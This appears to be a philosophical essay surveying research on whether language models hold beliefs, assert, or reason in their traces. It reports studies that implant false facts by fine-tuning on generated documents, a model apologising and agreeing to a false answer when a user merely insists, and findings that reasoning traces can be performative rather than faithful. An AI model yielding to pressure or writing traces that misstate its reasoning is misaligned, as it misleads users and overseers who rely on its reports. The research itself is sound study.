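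*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) makes a related comparison between asserting a sentence and reading it aloud, though it studies models' answers rather than their activations. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that a sentence such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could well be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that a speaker who asserts something represents herself as believing it. The researchers asked 12 models whether sentences of Moore's kind made sense when a woman called Robin said them sincerely. They then changed the story so that a teacher has asked Robin to read out the sentence on her worksheet, "The side gate is closed", and add a comment, and she adds, "but I don't believe that."

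The models accepted Robin's words more often in the classroom, by 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and by 40 when they did not. The classroom made little difference to how often they accepted "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which Robin does not read aloud. The models were therefore responding to whether she was asserting the sentence, not just to the mention of a classroom.

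Zheng and colleagues doubt that the models reached these answers by reasoning about Robin's state of mind. Moore's name appeared in more than 89 per cent of the reasoning traces from some models. The models' answers were also inconsistent. When asked what they would say if they had evidence of rain but believed it was dry, they answered that it was not raining. But when asked who might utter Moore's sentence, they included a speaker with that same evidence and belief. Even consistent answers would have been about Robin's assertions, which a model can classify correctly without asserting anything itself.

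### Implanting a false fact

Researchers can also try to give a model a new belief, rather than look for one it already has, and see what changes. Ramsey and colleagues had argued that a network has no separate part for each thing it knows, so changing one fact without disturbing the others would count against their argument. But beliefs also have consequences, and someone who comes to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should change her travel plans. An edit that altered one sentence and nothing else would therefore not have changed a belief.

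Chalmers recounts how Kevin Meng and colleagues tested this example in 2022. A model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They scrambled the activations for the tower's name so that the model no longer produced "Paris", then restored the original activations one part at a time. Restoring the final token's activations in the last layer did most to bring "Paris" back, as one would expect, and restoring certain activations in a middle layer did the next most. After the researchers altered the weights in that middle layer, the model completed the sentence with "Rome" and also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. Yet it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would complete both sentences correctly, so the edit seems to have changed the model's output when given the tower's name more than a belief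 about where the tower is.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) compares three ways of implanting more complicated facts. The first is to state them in the prompt. The second is to break each story into single sentences and then edit the weights. The third is to have a language model write research papers, news articles and textbooks that take the false fact for granted, and then fine-tune on them. According to Sturgeon and colleagues, the study found that fine-tuning can produce states that behave much like real knowledge, but that implanted facts are fragile when they contradict basic knowledge of the world. This is roughly what one would expect of belief, since a reader is more likely to accept a false report about a minor scandal than one about gravity.

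A control would make the comparison with belief stronger. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on news reports of the false fact and another on novels in which it is true. If both copies later relied on it equally when answering ordinary questions, training would have implanted the content regardless of whether the documents presented it as fact or fiction.

Sturgeon and colleagues applied two tests adapted from this work to their role-playing models. They put a false claim in the model's mouth and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The results for Llama were as follows:

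| Training | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim | Rise in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 14% | 35% | 0.05 |
| Open Character Training | 62% | 70% | 0.12 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | 0.28 |

Reasoning from a claim is a better test of belief than defending it, because a sensible person might give up a belief on hearing that many experts disagree, and an actor playing a stubborn character would keep defending claims he doesn't believe. But reasoning from a claim isn't enough to show belief either, since anyone can draw conclusions within a story. Open Character Training produced a model that usually defended the character's errors and reasoned from them, although the probe's readings for those errors had risen only a little. If the probe detects the model's own view, this is the result we would expect from a committed performance.

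### Degrees of belief

Researchers often attribute credences, or degrees of belief, to language models. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that scientists mean these attributions literally. They also argue that it is at least plausible that models have credences, although the evidence is inconclusive. Even if models do have them, Keeling and Street argue, the figures scientists report may generally be wrong, because the methods used to measure credences may not track them.

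Economists can infer what people believe from the bets they prefer. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a language model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about them. Researchers therefore ask the model how confident it is, ask it the same question many times, or look at the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, though each method has its own weakness.

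A *confidence report* is also text that the model generates. When a model writes "I am 90 per cent sure", it may be producing the kind of figure people usually give in such a conversation. Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that a model asked about its beliefs looks up an internal record of them. One reply is to compare the reports with the model's accuracy. If the model is right nine times out of ten when it reports 90 per cent confidence, the figure is informative, but the model might have learned which topics are easy without being more or less confident about any particular answer.

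How often a model gives an answer in repeated samples depends on the sampling settings. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3. Lowering a setting called the temperature exaggerates this difference. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so "yes" comes up about 84 per cent of the time (0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09)). At a temperature of zero, it comes up every time. The model's activations for the question are the same throughout, so these percentages can't all be its credence. A researcher could respond by fixing the temperature at 1, where the samples follow the model's own probabilities. But repeated sampling is then only a slow way of estimating the token probabilities, so agreement between the two methods doesn't confirm that either measures credence.

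*Token probabilities* depend on both the information a model has and what the text calls for. Von Klinski and colleagues gave models a series of wrong answers and a rule that rewarded them, which made wrong answers more probable. Three of the probes they tried on Llama still separated right from wrong answers perfectly, whereas a credence based on token probabilities would have implied that the model's beliefs about the facts had changed. It helps to measure probabilities only when the model is asked a plain question and has no reason to say anything false, and to add together the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer. But this measures the credence of the helpful assistant, and one has to assume that it is also the model's.

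A probe's output is not necessarily a credence either, even if it lies between 0 and 1. The training loss scores the probe's output and is not used to train the model. Contrast-consistent search also pushes the outputs toward 0 and 1, however uncertain the model may be. A probe that outputs 0.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no" has a loss of 0.16, which falls to 0.0001 if it outputs 0.99 and 0.01. A sentence such as "There is an even number of stars in the Milky Way" is a good test of a probe, because nobody could have grounds for a credence far from 0.5.

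*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin, 2026) may be the best reply to Keeling and Street. Smolin infers one hidden quantity, interpreted as a degree of belief, from a model's outputs rather than relying on any single measurement, and then tests whether that quantity predicts how the model will respond to new prompts. For highly capable models, the predictions are accurate enough to be useful, and they generally improve as models become more capable.

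If a belief is whatever makes behaviour predictable, as Dennett's remark about the chess program suggests, this comes close to showing that such models have beliefs. Fodor would still want to find the inner state that produces the behaviour. The test also doesn't establish whether the belief is the model's own or that of a character it is playing. A model that consistently played Aristotle would also pass, because attributing to it a high degree of belief that the Sun moves around the Earth would predict nearly everything it said about astronomy.

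## Whether a model's answers are evidence of judgement

Most people who credit a chatbot with knowledge rely on its answers and have never looked at its activations. They ask it for the capital of Australia, it answers "Canberra", and they conclude that it knows. Few would question this inference about a person, because people who answer a plain question usually say what they think. Whether the inference works for a model depends on what kind of act the answer is and what best explains the answer.

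### Is the answer an assertion?

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons for taking seriously the idea that chatbots assert things. First, providing information is arguably part of a chatbot's function, since developers fine-tune it to be accurate and people keep using it because it is right often enough. Second, a chatbot can also ask, warn, quote or make up a story, and users treat these differently from statements of fact. People who complain that a chatbot "hallucinated" a court case would not mind an invented trial in a short story they had requested, so they must think it presented the court case as fact. Third, chatbots behave much as people do after asserting something. Unlike a speaking clock, a chatbot can give reasons for an answer when a user challenges it, and can withdraw a claim that turns out to be wrong.

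The objections concern what it takes to assert something. Someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone understands the sentence but asserts nothing. Many philosophers therefore require an asserter to be able to believe what she says and to intend to say it, and some deny that chatbots can do either. Others doubt that a system trained only on text understands words such as "red". Paul Grice's 1957 account is stricter. It requires the speaker to intend that her hearer form a belief, recognise this intention, and believe her partly because he recognises it. Studies up to 2024 found that language models reasoned unreliably about other minds, but Williams and Bayne point out that Grice's conditions may be too strict even for ordinary adult conversation.

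Butlin and Viebahn argue that an asserter must be open to *sanction*. Other people must keep track of its credibility, it must be sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for it. They think some chatbots may meet the first two conditions, because users notice which chatbots are reliable and fine-tuning adjusts chatbots in response to human ratings. But they see little reason to think that anything is bad for a chatbot. To show why the third condition matters, they imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report a wrong reading. It responds to the reports but still seems to assert nothing. The third condition may be too strict, though, because a dying man who no longer cares what anyone thinks of him can still assert that the money is under the floorboards.

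Two compromise views avoid crediting the chatbot with any of these capacities. On the proxy view, which Nickel proposed in 2013, a machine speaks on someone else's behalf, like an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She does the talking, but the request is her father's. For a chatbot, it is hard to find anyone in the father's position. A police department that endorses every fine its automated system writes might count as the author of those fines, but nobody at a chatbot's developer has endorsed its sentence about Canberra. On the fictionalist view, set out in Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023), users play a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a speaker, as children might pretend that a cardboard box is a fire engine. Williams and Bayne object that this view leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator.

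They propose instead that chatbots are *proto-asserters*. A toddler who answers "Zoo!" when asked about her day does something like asserting that she went to the zoo, although she may only partly understand the word and know little about what her listener is thinking. They think chatbots similarly have some features of an asserter but lack others, or have them only in part. In 2022, Green and Michel denied that asserting comes in degrees, any more than promising or betting does. If Green and Michel are right, a child's "Zoo!" must become an assertion at a particular moment, which is hard to believe.

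The category of proto-asserter is less useful for questions about judgement, because a proto-asserter might lack the feature that judging requires. Williams and Bayne's case for belief-like states draws on chatbots' activations as well as their answers. They cite experiments in which Marks and Tegmark shifted models' activations along an internal "truth" direction, and the models then treated false statements as true.

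### Assertion without judgement

Even a full assertion need not express a judgement. A press officer who announces that a factory is safe while believing it isn't has still asserted that it is safe, which is why people can accuse her of lying.

Sellars also modelled judging on spontaneous speech addressed to nobody, such as Mara's "It's raining". A chatbot writes "Canberra" for a user, after training that rewarded answers people liked. A reasoning trace, which the model writes before its answer, is closer to the speech Sellars had in mind. To infer an inner judgement from the answer, we have to argue, as Jones did, that an inner episode explains the answer better than anything else would. The press officer's instructions explain her announcement better than any belief about the factory. For a chatbot, the rival explanations include imitating the training text, playing a part and agreeing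 with the user.

### From answering to believing

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that we can start from ordinary observation and reach a complete mind in a few steps. Their argument runs as follows:

1. ChatGPT understands many of the questions people ask it and answers them correctly.
2. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean and how their meanings combine.
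3. Anything that reliably gives correct answers to varied questions on a topic knows things about that topic.
4. Anything that knows something also believes it.
5. Anything that answers questions performs speech acts, and speech acts are actions.
6. Anything that acts has intentions.
7. Anything that has intentions has goals.
8. Anything that can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit the questions, can reason.

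Cappelen and Dever infer from ChatGPT's correct answers that it has knowledge, and therefore beliefs. They also treat answering as an action, from which they infer intentions and goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They don't claim that these connections are true by definition, but they think it is reasonable to infer an intention from an action, and that giving up the inference would take strong evidence. They consider a model's inner workings irrelevant, since people learn about one another's minds without examining brains. They also argue that mistakes don't prove a mind is absent, because children give bizarre answers and adults remember things that never happened.

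The argument depends mostly on its first step, the observation that ChatGPT answers questions. A pocket calculator reliably gives correct answers to varied questions about multiplication. If that counted as answering in the relevant sense, the calculator would know arithmetic, perform speech acts and have goals. Cappelen and Dever can reply that a calculator doesn't understand questions and, unlike ChatGPT, can't acknowledge a mistake when a user points one out. But the observation then includes the claim that ChatGPT understands questions, which is what a sceptic doubts.

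People who take a model's answers as evidence of judgement would say, correctly, that we observe understanding in other people without first needing a theory of it. But people who watched the horse Clever Hans also thought they were observing understanding, until controlled tests showed otherwise. Such observations are reasonable initial evidence, but their strength depends on whether the apparent understanding persists when someone changes the circumstances.

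Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that the model has standing beliefs and speaks with a purpose. It can't show that an inner episode of judging produced the word "Canberra", because none of its steps are about what happens inside the model.

### New names

People can learn the capital of Australia from a library, even though a library has no beliefs. The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as a similar *cultural technology*, a means of passing on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop the idea into a view they call *bibliotechnism*, according to which models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, any meaning in a model's text must come from what people meant, just as "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page refers to the poet because the biographer who wrote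 the original used the name for him.

Models write many sentences that nobody has written before, but Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnism can explain why these sentences are meaningful. On their account, the words inherit their meanings from the training text. Whole sentences can be meaningful too, because whether a model produces intelligible text depends on whether it was trained on intelligible text.

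New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for them and state true facts about them using only that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though presumably nobody had called him that before. In a harder task, a model would draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts and then describe it, so that the things named would be new as well as the names.

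If these names don't get their reference from the training text, perhaps they get it from people in some other way. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities and find a difficulty with each:

- Human raters might supply it during fine-tuning. But models without this training also write text that seems meaningful.
- The developers might have intended the model's words to have meaning. But another team could have built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are.
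- The user might intend the new name to refer to someone. But a random text generator could happen to produce the same prompt.
- Readers might give the name its reference by how they understand it. But they could also learn about the weather from a frog whose croak sounds like "rain" and comes only before rain, and the croak isn't an English word.

It would be simpler to say that the model *intends* "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. *Interpretationism* permits this, because it holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. A good explanation predicts accurately, covers a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. "The apple wants to reach the ground" is easy to use but predicts little, since we can't tell independently when the apple wants to fall. Treating ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, as a table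 of stock replies predicts its mistakes better than attributing beliefs to it, even though it might fool someone for an hour. For a modern model, the hypothesis that it intends the name to refer to Robespierre also predicts how it would answer further questions about Starlight.

In an early version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald argued that anyone with some confidence in interpretationism should count the new names as evidence that models have beliefs. They admitted they were assuming models could do such tasks. In the published version, they conclude more cautiously that interpretationists have a simple solution to the problem.

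Defenders of bibliotechnism can reply that a system's output may get its reference from its designers' intentions. Software that anonymises court records might replace "John Smith" with "Witness Q" throughout. "Witness Q" then refers to John Smith, although the software intends nothing, because its designers built it for this purpose. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* similarly appeals to design intention to explain how a model's names refer. Lederman and Mahowald's objection about the other team of developers is weaker than it looks, because someone could accept that the same output would mean less coming from a system built for a different purpose.

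An experiment could help decide whether there was an intention. Researchers could stop the model after it writes "Marion Starlight" but before it gives any facts, and ask many copies of the conversation who she is. If the answers ranged from Cleopatra to Newton, the model had produced the name without having anyone in mind, and only the later description linked it to Robespierre. If nearly all the copies answered "Robespierre", something had probably fixed the reference already. That result would be more convincing if copies that had invented other names consistently identified other people.

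DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that this way of interpreting behaviour attributes minds too freely. We can explain a robot vacuum cleaner's behaviour by saying it wants to clean the flat, but he thinks such explanations mislead people about what machines are like. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term *quasi-belief* to avoid this problem. A model has a quasi-belief that Canberra is the capital if its behaviour fits that interpretation, whether or not it has a genuine belief. The term lets people agree about a model's behaviour while they disagree about its mind. But Jones took thoughts to be inner causes of behaviour, and a quasi-belief need not be one.

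### When "belief" is the wrong word

Murray Shanahan wrote that a bare language model "does not really know anything". Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explains that he was making a point about words, in the spirit of Wittgenstein's later philosophy. His claim that language models do not literally have beliefs means that "belief" is not always an appropriate word for them, even when it would suit a person who said the same thing. Some readers had instead taken him to mean that a chatbot cannot have beliefs because it is just a next-token predictor.

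For Shanahan, "belief" was originally a word for people and animals that find things out and change what they do as a result. If someone asks whether a pot is full of water, a person can walk over, look inside and report back, but a simple chatbot can't, however well it writes. He orders systems by how close they come to this, with "belief" needing fewer caveats at each stage. A bare model only computes probabilities, while a chatbot takes part in conversations. Some systems can also take in images, and others can fetch web pages or run programs. A robot can go and look at the pot.

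By this standard, the word suits many assistants better than it suited the first chatbots. An assistant that checks a government website and corrects a draft that named the wrong capital of Australia is doing something quite like checking a fact by observation. It still depends on what other people have written, as nearly everyone does when they learn a country's capital.

In 2023 Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested describing a model's behaviour as *role play*. We can then say that a character believes something without saying that the model does. On Mallory's view, by contrast, the users do the pretending. If the model is role-playing, "Canberra" is an answer that suits the character of a helpful assistant, and it can be true without revealing what the model thinks.

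Comparing a model to an actor has limits, because a human actor has opinions of his own apart from the role, and it is unclear whether a model has anything similar. Playing a role also doesn't rule out belief. A newly qualified doctor may act more confident than she feels while believing every diagnosis she gives. So even if a model is playing an assistant when it answers "Canberra", it might still believe the answer.

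### Representations and stable dispositions

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish having representations from having beliefs. They argue that language models meet the main conditions for representation, because their internal states carry information about the world, affect the output and support reasoning. But beliefs also require stable dispositions to act. Someone who believes that Canberra is Australia's capital will rely on this in many situations, such as addressing a letter or helping a child with homework.

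They don't think being limited to text is a serious obstacle, since people also do many things by writing. They cite a 2024 study by Mei and colleagues of the ultimatum game as evidence that models can plan. In this game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. ChatGPT-3 made more generous proposals after playing the responder. ChatGPT-4's proposals did not change, but it asked for less as a responder after playing the proposer. These changes suggest that the models adjusted to the other player's position, but the changes could also reflect a tendency to stay consistent with earlier text.

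Agents that write software are stronger evidence of judgement. Such an agent can break a task into parts, edit several files, run tests and revise its plan when a test fails. We would naturally say that it first believed the fault was in one file and then, after a test, believed it was in another. Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications. The user sets the agent's goals, and each session begins without memories of the last. Its apparent goals may also be a patchwork of tendencies from training, the developer's instructions and the user's requests, with no clear order of priority.

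Having goals given by someone else doesn't seem to prevent a model from making judgements, since an employee can form her own view of a fault that her manager told her to fix. A lack of long-term memory doesn't seem to prevent it either, because a judgement may take only a moment. A greater worry is that a different tendency may take over whenever the instructions change, so a state that guides the model in one task might have no influence in the next.

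As Shanahan and others have noted, a slight change in a prompt can make a model behave very differently. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this kind of instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that an agent playing chess in one conversation has no interest in a poem from another. Or the model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe to achieve that goal.

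The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if its owner can revise it in response to strong contrary evidence. A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model can still learn from information in the prompt. Its answer should therefore change when the prompt contains good evidence against it, and stay the same when someone merely rewords the question.

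### Canberra or Sydney?

Suppose a model answers a plain question by saying that the capital of Australia is Canberra. In another conversation, the user asks it to play Reg, a comic character who gets all his geography wrong, and it writes that the capital is Sydney. In a third, it first answers "Canberra", but the user insists on Sydney without giving a reason, and the model apologises and agrees. The table shows what each position implies about the two Sydney answers.

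| Position | "Sydney" when playing Reg | "Sydney" when the user insists |
|---|---|---|
| Cappelen and Dever | The model is pretending and still believes it is Canberra | It has changed its mind or is being insincere |
| Williams and Bayne | Pretence, not an attempt to assert | A retraction without good reason, which makes it less like a full asserter |
| Lederman and Mahowald's interpretationist | The attitudes that best predict its other behaviour | The attitudes that best predict its other behaviour |
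| Shanahan | "Belief" suits Reg, within the role | "Belief" needs caveats, but fewer if the model can check |
| Role play | A line for Reg | A line for an obliging assistant |
| Goldstein and Levinstein: separate agents | A new agent, perhaps with its own belief | Separate agents don't explain a change within one conversation |
| Goldstein and Levinstein: pleasing the user | It believes it is Canberra but does as the user asks | It believes it is Canberra but says what the user wants |

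Reg's answer is weak evidence against belief, because a person who knew the capital could also play Reg. The concession is more informative, because nobody asked the model to pretend.

Researchers could test whether a model has changed its mind by giving it a related task. After it agrees with a user that Australia's capital is Sydney, they could ask it to book a flight to the capital. If it conceded in 100 conversations and then booked Canberra in 90 of them, the concession would seem to be mostly verbal, as expected if the model were trying to please the user. If it booked Sydney in 90, it might have changed its mind or might still be going along with the user. A task for someone else could separate these explanations. If the model wrote "Canberra" in an answer key for another teacher while still telling the user "Sydney", it was probably trying to please the user. If it wrote "Sydney"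 in the key too, a change of mind would be more likely.

Researchers could also vary the reason for changing the answer. One user might simply repeat "Sydney", while another shows the model a convincing news report that the government has moved the capital. A model that believes its answer should give way to the report more often than to repetition. If it gives way equally often to both, it is probably following the user and not the evidence. It should also stick to "Canberra" when the question changes to "Which city is Australia's seat of government?" (A truth probe could provide a further check while the model writes "Sydney".)

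Suppose the model passes all these tests: it books flights to Canberra even after agreeing with the user, changes its answer for good reasons and gives the same answer however the question is worded. Imitation of familiar text would then be a poor explanation, because the model would be using the same information across different tasks, sometimes against the user's wishes. Someone who favours the role-play reading could still say that only the assistant character believes Canberra is the capital. But that belief would guide the model's actions outside the conversation, such as booking real flights, and a purely fictional belief wouldn't normally do that.

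## Whether written reasoning is thinking out loud

Before an assistant books that flight to Canberra, it may write several unprompted paragraphs. In them it might note that the user insists on Sydney, recall that Parliament sits in Canberra, and conclude that the flight should go there. Like Mara's remarks, such a reasoning trace has no obvious audience. It is also in English, so researchers don't have to decode it from activations.

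### How a model uses its own text

Suppose a user asks a model for 17 × 24. After a marker that opens its reasoning, the model writes "17 × 20 is 340. 17 × 4 is 68. The total is 408." Another marker closes the reasoning, and the model gives its answer. The same network produces the reasoning and the answer, and everything it has written becomes part of its input. When the model reaches the total, its attention can therefore draw on the vectors at "340" and "68".

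A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before it outputs a token, but each token it writes gives it another pass through those layers. Millière and Buckner explain that a model that writes out intermediate steps can therefore solve problems that require too many dependent steps for a single pass. Buckner's *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* describes a 2022 test in which adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic questions raised the accuracy of one version of GPT-3 from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent.

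The extra passes might help even if the words meant nothing. Buckner also reports that in 2024 Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained models to write rows of dots before answering. With the dots, the models reached 94 to 100 per cent accuracy on two artificial tasks that they could not solve without them. Dots have no content, so the benefit must have come from hidden computation at those positions.

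### English as an inner language

Some systems also keep their sentences and use them later. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss *language agents*, which combine a language model with a memory and a program that decides when to consult it. Their main example is a set of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent works roughly as follows:

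1. It records what it observes as English sentences in a file.
2. The language model, a version of GPT-3.5, rates the sentences for importance and selects the relevant ones.
3. The model writes generalisations about the agent's relationships and values, and the program adds them to the file.
4. The model writes a plan for the day, which also goes into the file and guides what the agent does.

One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like.

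Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply three conditions that Fodor set for beliefs and desires. The states must be able to be true or false (or, for desires, satisfied or not), they must have causal powers, and the generalisations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them. The sentences in the file seem to meet all three conditions, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the agents satisfy the language of thought hypothesis, with English as their language of thought.

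The file has the structure that Fodor wanted. A resident's name is literally present in every sentence about her, so his objection to Smolensky's tensor products does not apply. The "belief box" is an actual place, and researchers can change its contents with a text editor. If they changed the date of the party from 14 to 13 February, the agent should turn up a day early.

But a forgetful person whose diary had the wrong date would do the same, and people don't think in their diaries. To use a stored sentence, the agent has to feed it to the language model, which converts it into vectors. The step from "The party is today" to "I should leave now" takes place among those vectors, unless the model writes out intermediate steps. Fodor's hypothesis is about the medium in which such steps occur, and no part of the agent's program draws conclusions from the form of the stored sentences.

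Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that the agent is the whole system, including the file, and that none of Fodor's three conditions concerns the medium of reasoning. This is a good defence of the claim that the agent has beliefs. The claim about its language of thought needs further support, because English might be only the language of its memory.

### Speech that turns inward

Young children often talk to themselves. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget regarded this as immature conversation that they outgrow, whereas the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought it helped them to think. A child learning to tie her shoes may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears, which keeps the steps in order and her attention on the laces. Vygotsky held that this speech gradually becomes a mutter and then silent inner speech, which adults still use.

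Buckner proposes that language models could play this role in a larger system. He doubts that a language model alone is a plausible agent, because it lacks lasting memories, stable goals and a single point of view. Other components could supply these, and all the components could share information through text. Google's 2022 Inner Monologue robot is an early example. One program describes the scene in words, another reports whether the last action succeeded, and a language model plans the next action, all in one running text. When researchers made a block too heavy to lift and gave the robot a hint about why it had failed, the model proposed finding a lighter block.

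The robot makes all three of Sellars's moves in writing. It describes what its camera sees, derives a plan from the description and carries out the plan with its arm. It is weaker evidence for Buckner's developmental idea. Vygotsky thought that speech reshapes a child's other abilities as she grows, but the robot's designers mostly connected components that other people had already trained. Cédric Colas's agents fit that idea better. In a simulated kitchen, they describe what they have achieved and combine the descriptions into new goals, such as cooking two orange ingredients.

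Vygotsky's inner speech consists of imagined words, which Jones expressly left out of his theory of thoughts. According to Buckner, some people report almost no inner speech. In a 2024 study by Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan, such people did worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but not noticeably worse at switching between tasks. Buckner concludes that inner speech is one of several aids to reasoning. The finding does not count against Jones's theory, because the theory does not cover inner speech of this kind. If a trace is like Mara's spoken remarks, the model's counterpart of a silent thought would still have to be in its activations.

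### Mara's remarks and a model's trace

Suppose Mara's digital assistant writes in its trace, "Rain is forecast from eight. Mara walks to work at half past eight, so she will get wet. I'll remind her to take an umbrella." It then sends the reminder.

The trace is made of sentences, as Mara's own remarks are. It can contain "not" and "if", as well as suppositions labeled as such. As with other text, the wording does not determine whether a sentence is an assertion, since a model can also draft a story in its trace.

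The trace also reads like an inference. Millière and Buckner describe Paul Boghossian's stricter view that a thinker must take her premises to support her conclusion. Sellars requires less, since he allows that a child can infer without thinking about what entitles her to do so. But for the trace to be an inference, "she will get wet" must occur *because* the trace says that it will rain while she is walking. A premise can come before a conclusion it supports without producing that conclusion. Similarly, if the assistant would have sent the reminder whatever it had written, there was no language departure transition from "I'll remind her" to sending it.

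Spontaneity is harder to assess. Mara speaks candidly and to nobody. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) points out that most training of this kind rewards only the final answer. It doesn't reward a trace for pleasing a reader, which is a reason to expect candour, but it also doesn't reward true steps over false ones that lead to the same answer. Much of the worked reasoning in the model's training text was also written to explain things to others, as when a student shows her working to an examiner, and the model may have learned that style.

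Finally, Sellars thought that mature speakers can criticise what they and others say. Traces often contain "Wait" followed by a correction, and a user who can read the trace can object to a line of it. Some developers also check individual steps. As Young notes in *Lie to Me* (2026), Lightman and colleagues found that this works better for mathematics than checking only the answers. Developers who do this hold each sentence to a standard, as parents do when they correct a child's speech. However, a correction in a trace counts as self-criticism only if it can change what the model does afterwards, and a reader can't tell from the trace whether it can.

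### Cutting a trace short

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested which sentences in a reasoning trace matter. They cut each trace after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, each time making the model answer immediately and recording its confidence. They tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 on problems from mathematics, logic and science.

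Confidence in the answer usually jumped at a single sentence, which Scalena and colleagues call the *commitment boundary*. In the median trace from gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was 4.6 times the next largest. The boundary came after 13 to 23 per cent of the trace in many of Gemma's cases and after 43 to 68 per cent in gpt-oss-20b's. The models often questioned or rechecked the answer after the boundary, but confidence in it stayed high.

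The researchers also changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on hard mathematics problems by 1 to 5. In one condition they altered only sentences after the boundary, and in the other they removed those sentences and altered the ones up to it. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Changes up to the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
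| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

This is good evidence that the early sentences help produce the answer. Scalena and colleagues call the later ones *epiphenomenal*, meaning that they have little or no effect on the answer. That seems too strong, since changing half the later numbers altered the answer in 28 per cent of cases. Checking a correct sum also leaves the answer unchanged, but the check is still useful if it would have caught a mistake.

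The experiment is weaker evidence of how often models need their traces, because Scalena and colleagues excluded problems that the model could answer correctly without reasoning and kept only traces that raised its confidence substantially. On the excluded problems, the whole trace might make no difference.

The jump in confidence at the commitment boundary may not be a judgement. Buckner opens his essay with a passage in which Plato describes thinking as the soul's silent conversation with itself, which becomes an opinion when the soul reaches a decision, "whether slowly or with a sudden bound". The jump resembles the sudden bound, but researchers measure it by forcing the model to answer, and a forced answer may be a guess, like that of a student who must hand in her paper early. Some traces passed through one or more confident wrong guesses first, so high confidence alone does not show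 that the model has settled the question.

Other studies confirm that an answer can form before the written reasoning states it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined nine open-weight models on seven benchmarks and found that the answer often formed at a different point from where the trace stated it. In the most common mismatch, the trace went on reasoning after the answer had formed. The estimated timing depends on the method. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared forced answers with probes of the activations. When the two disagreed early in DeepSeek-R1's traces, the forced answer was more often correct, but for GPT-OSS the probe did better on one set of questions.

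### Correct paths from the wrong maze

A sentence can affect an answer even if its meaning plays no part. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues tested this with mazes, where a program can check every step. They trained small transformers from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Each example included a correct path and a trace from A*, a standard search algorithm that lists the squares it considers and their estimated costs. For another set of models, they kept each maze's correct path but replaced its trace with one from a different maze.

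Models trained only on paths solved 10.0 per cent of new mazes, those trained with the right traces solved 79.9 per cent, and those trained with swapped traces solved 83.3 per cent. But none of the traces that the last group wrote was valid for the maze it was solving. The difference was larger for models trained and tested on a more irregular type of maze, which solved 56.2 per cent with the right traces and 89.1 per cent with swapped ones.

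Even models trained on correct traces sometimes found the right path after an invalid trace. Further training that rewarded only correct paths could make this more common. On the irregular mazes, it raised accuracy from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent but lowered the share of correct answers with a valid trace from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. On the first type of maze, validity rose slightly. The validity test is strict, since one illegal step fails a trace.

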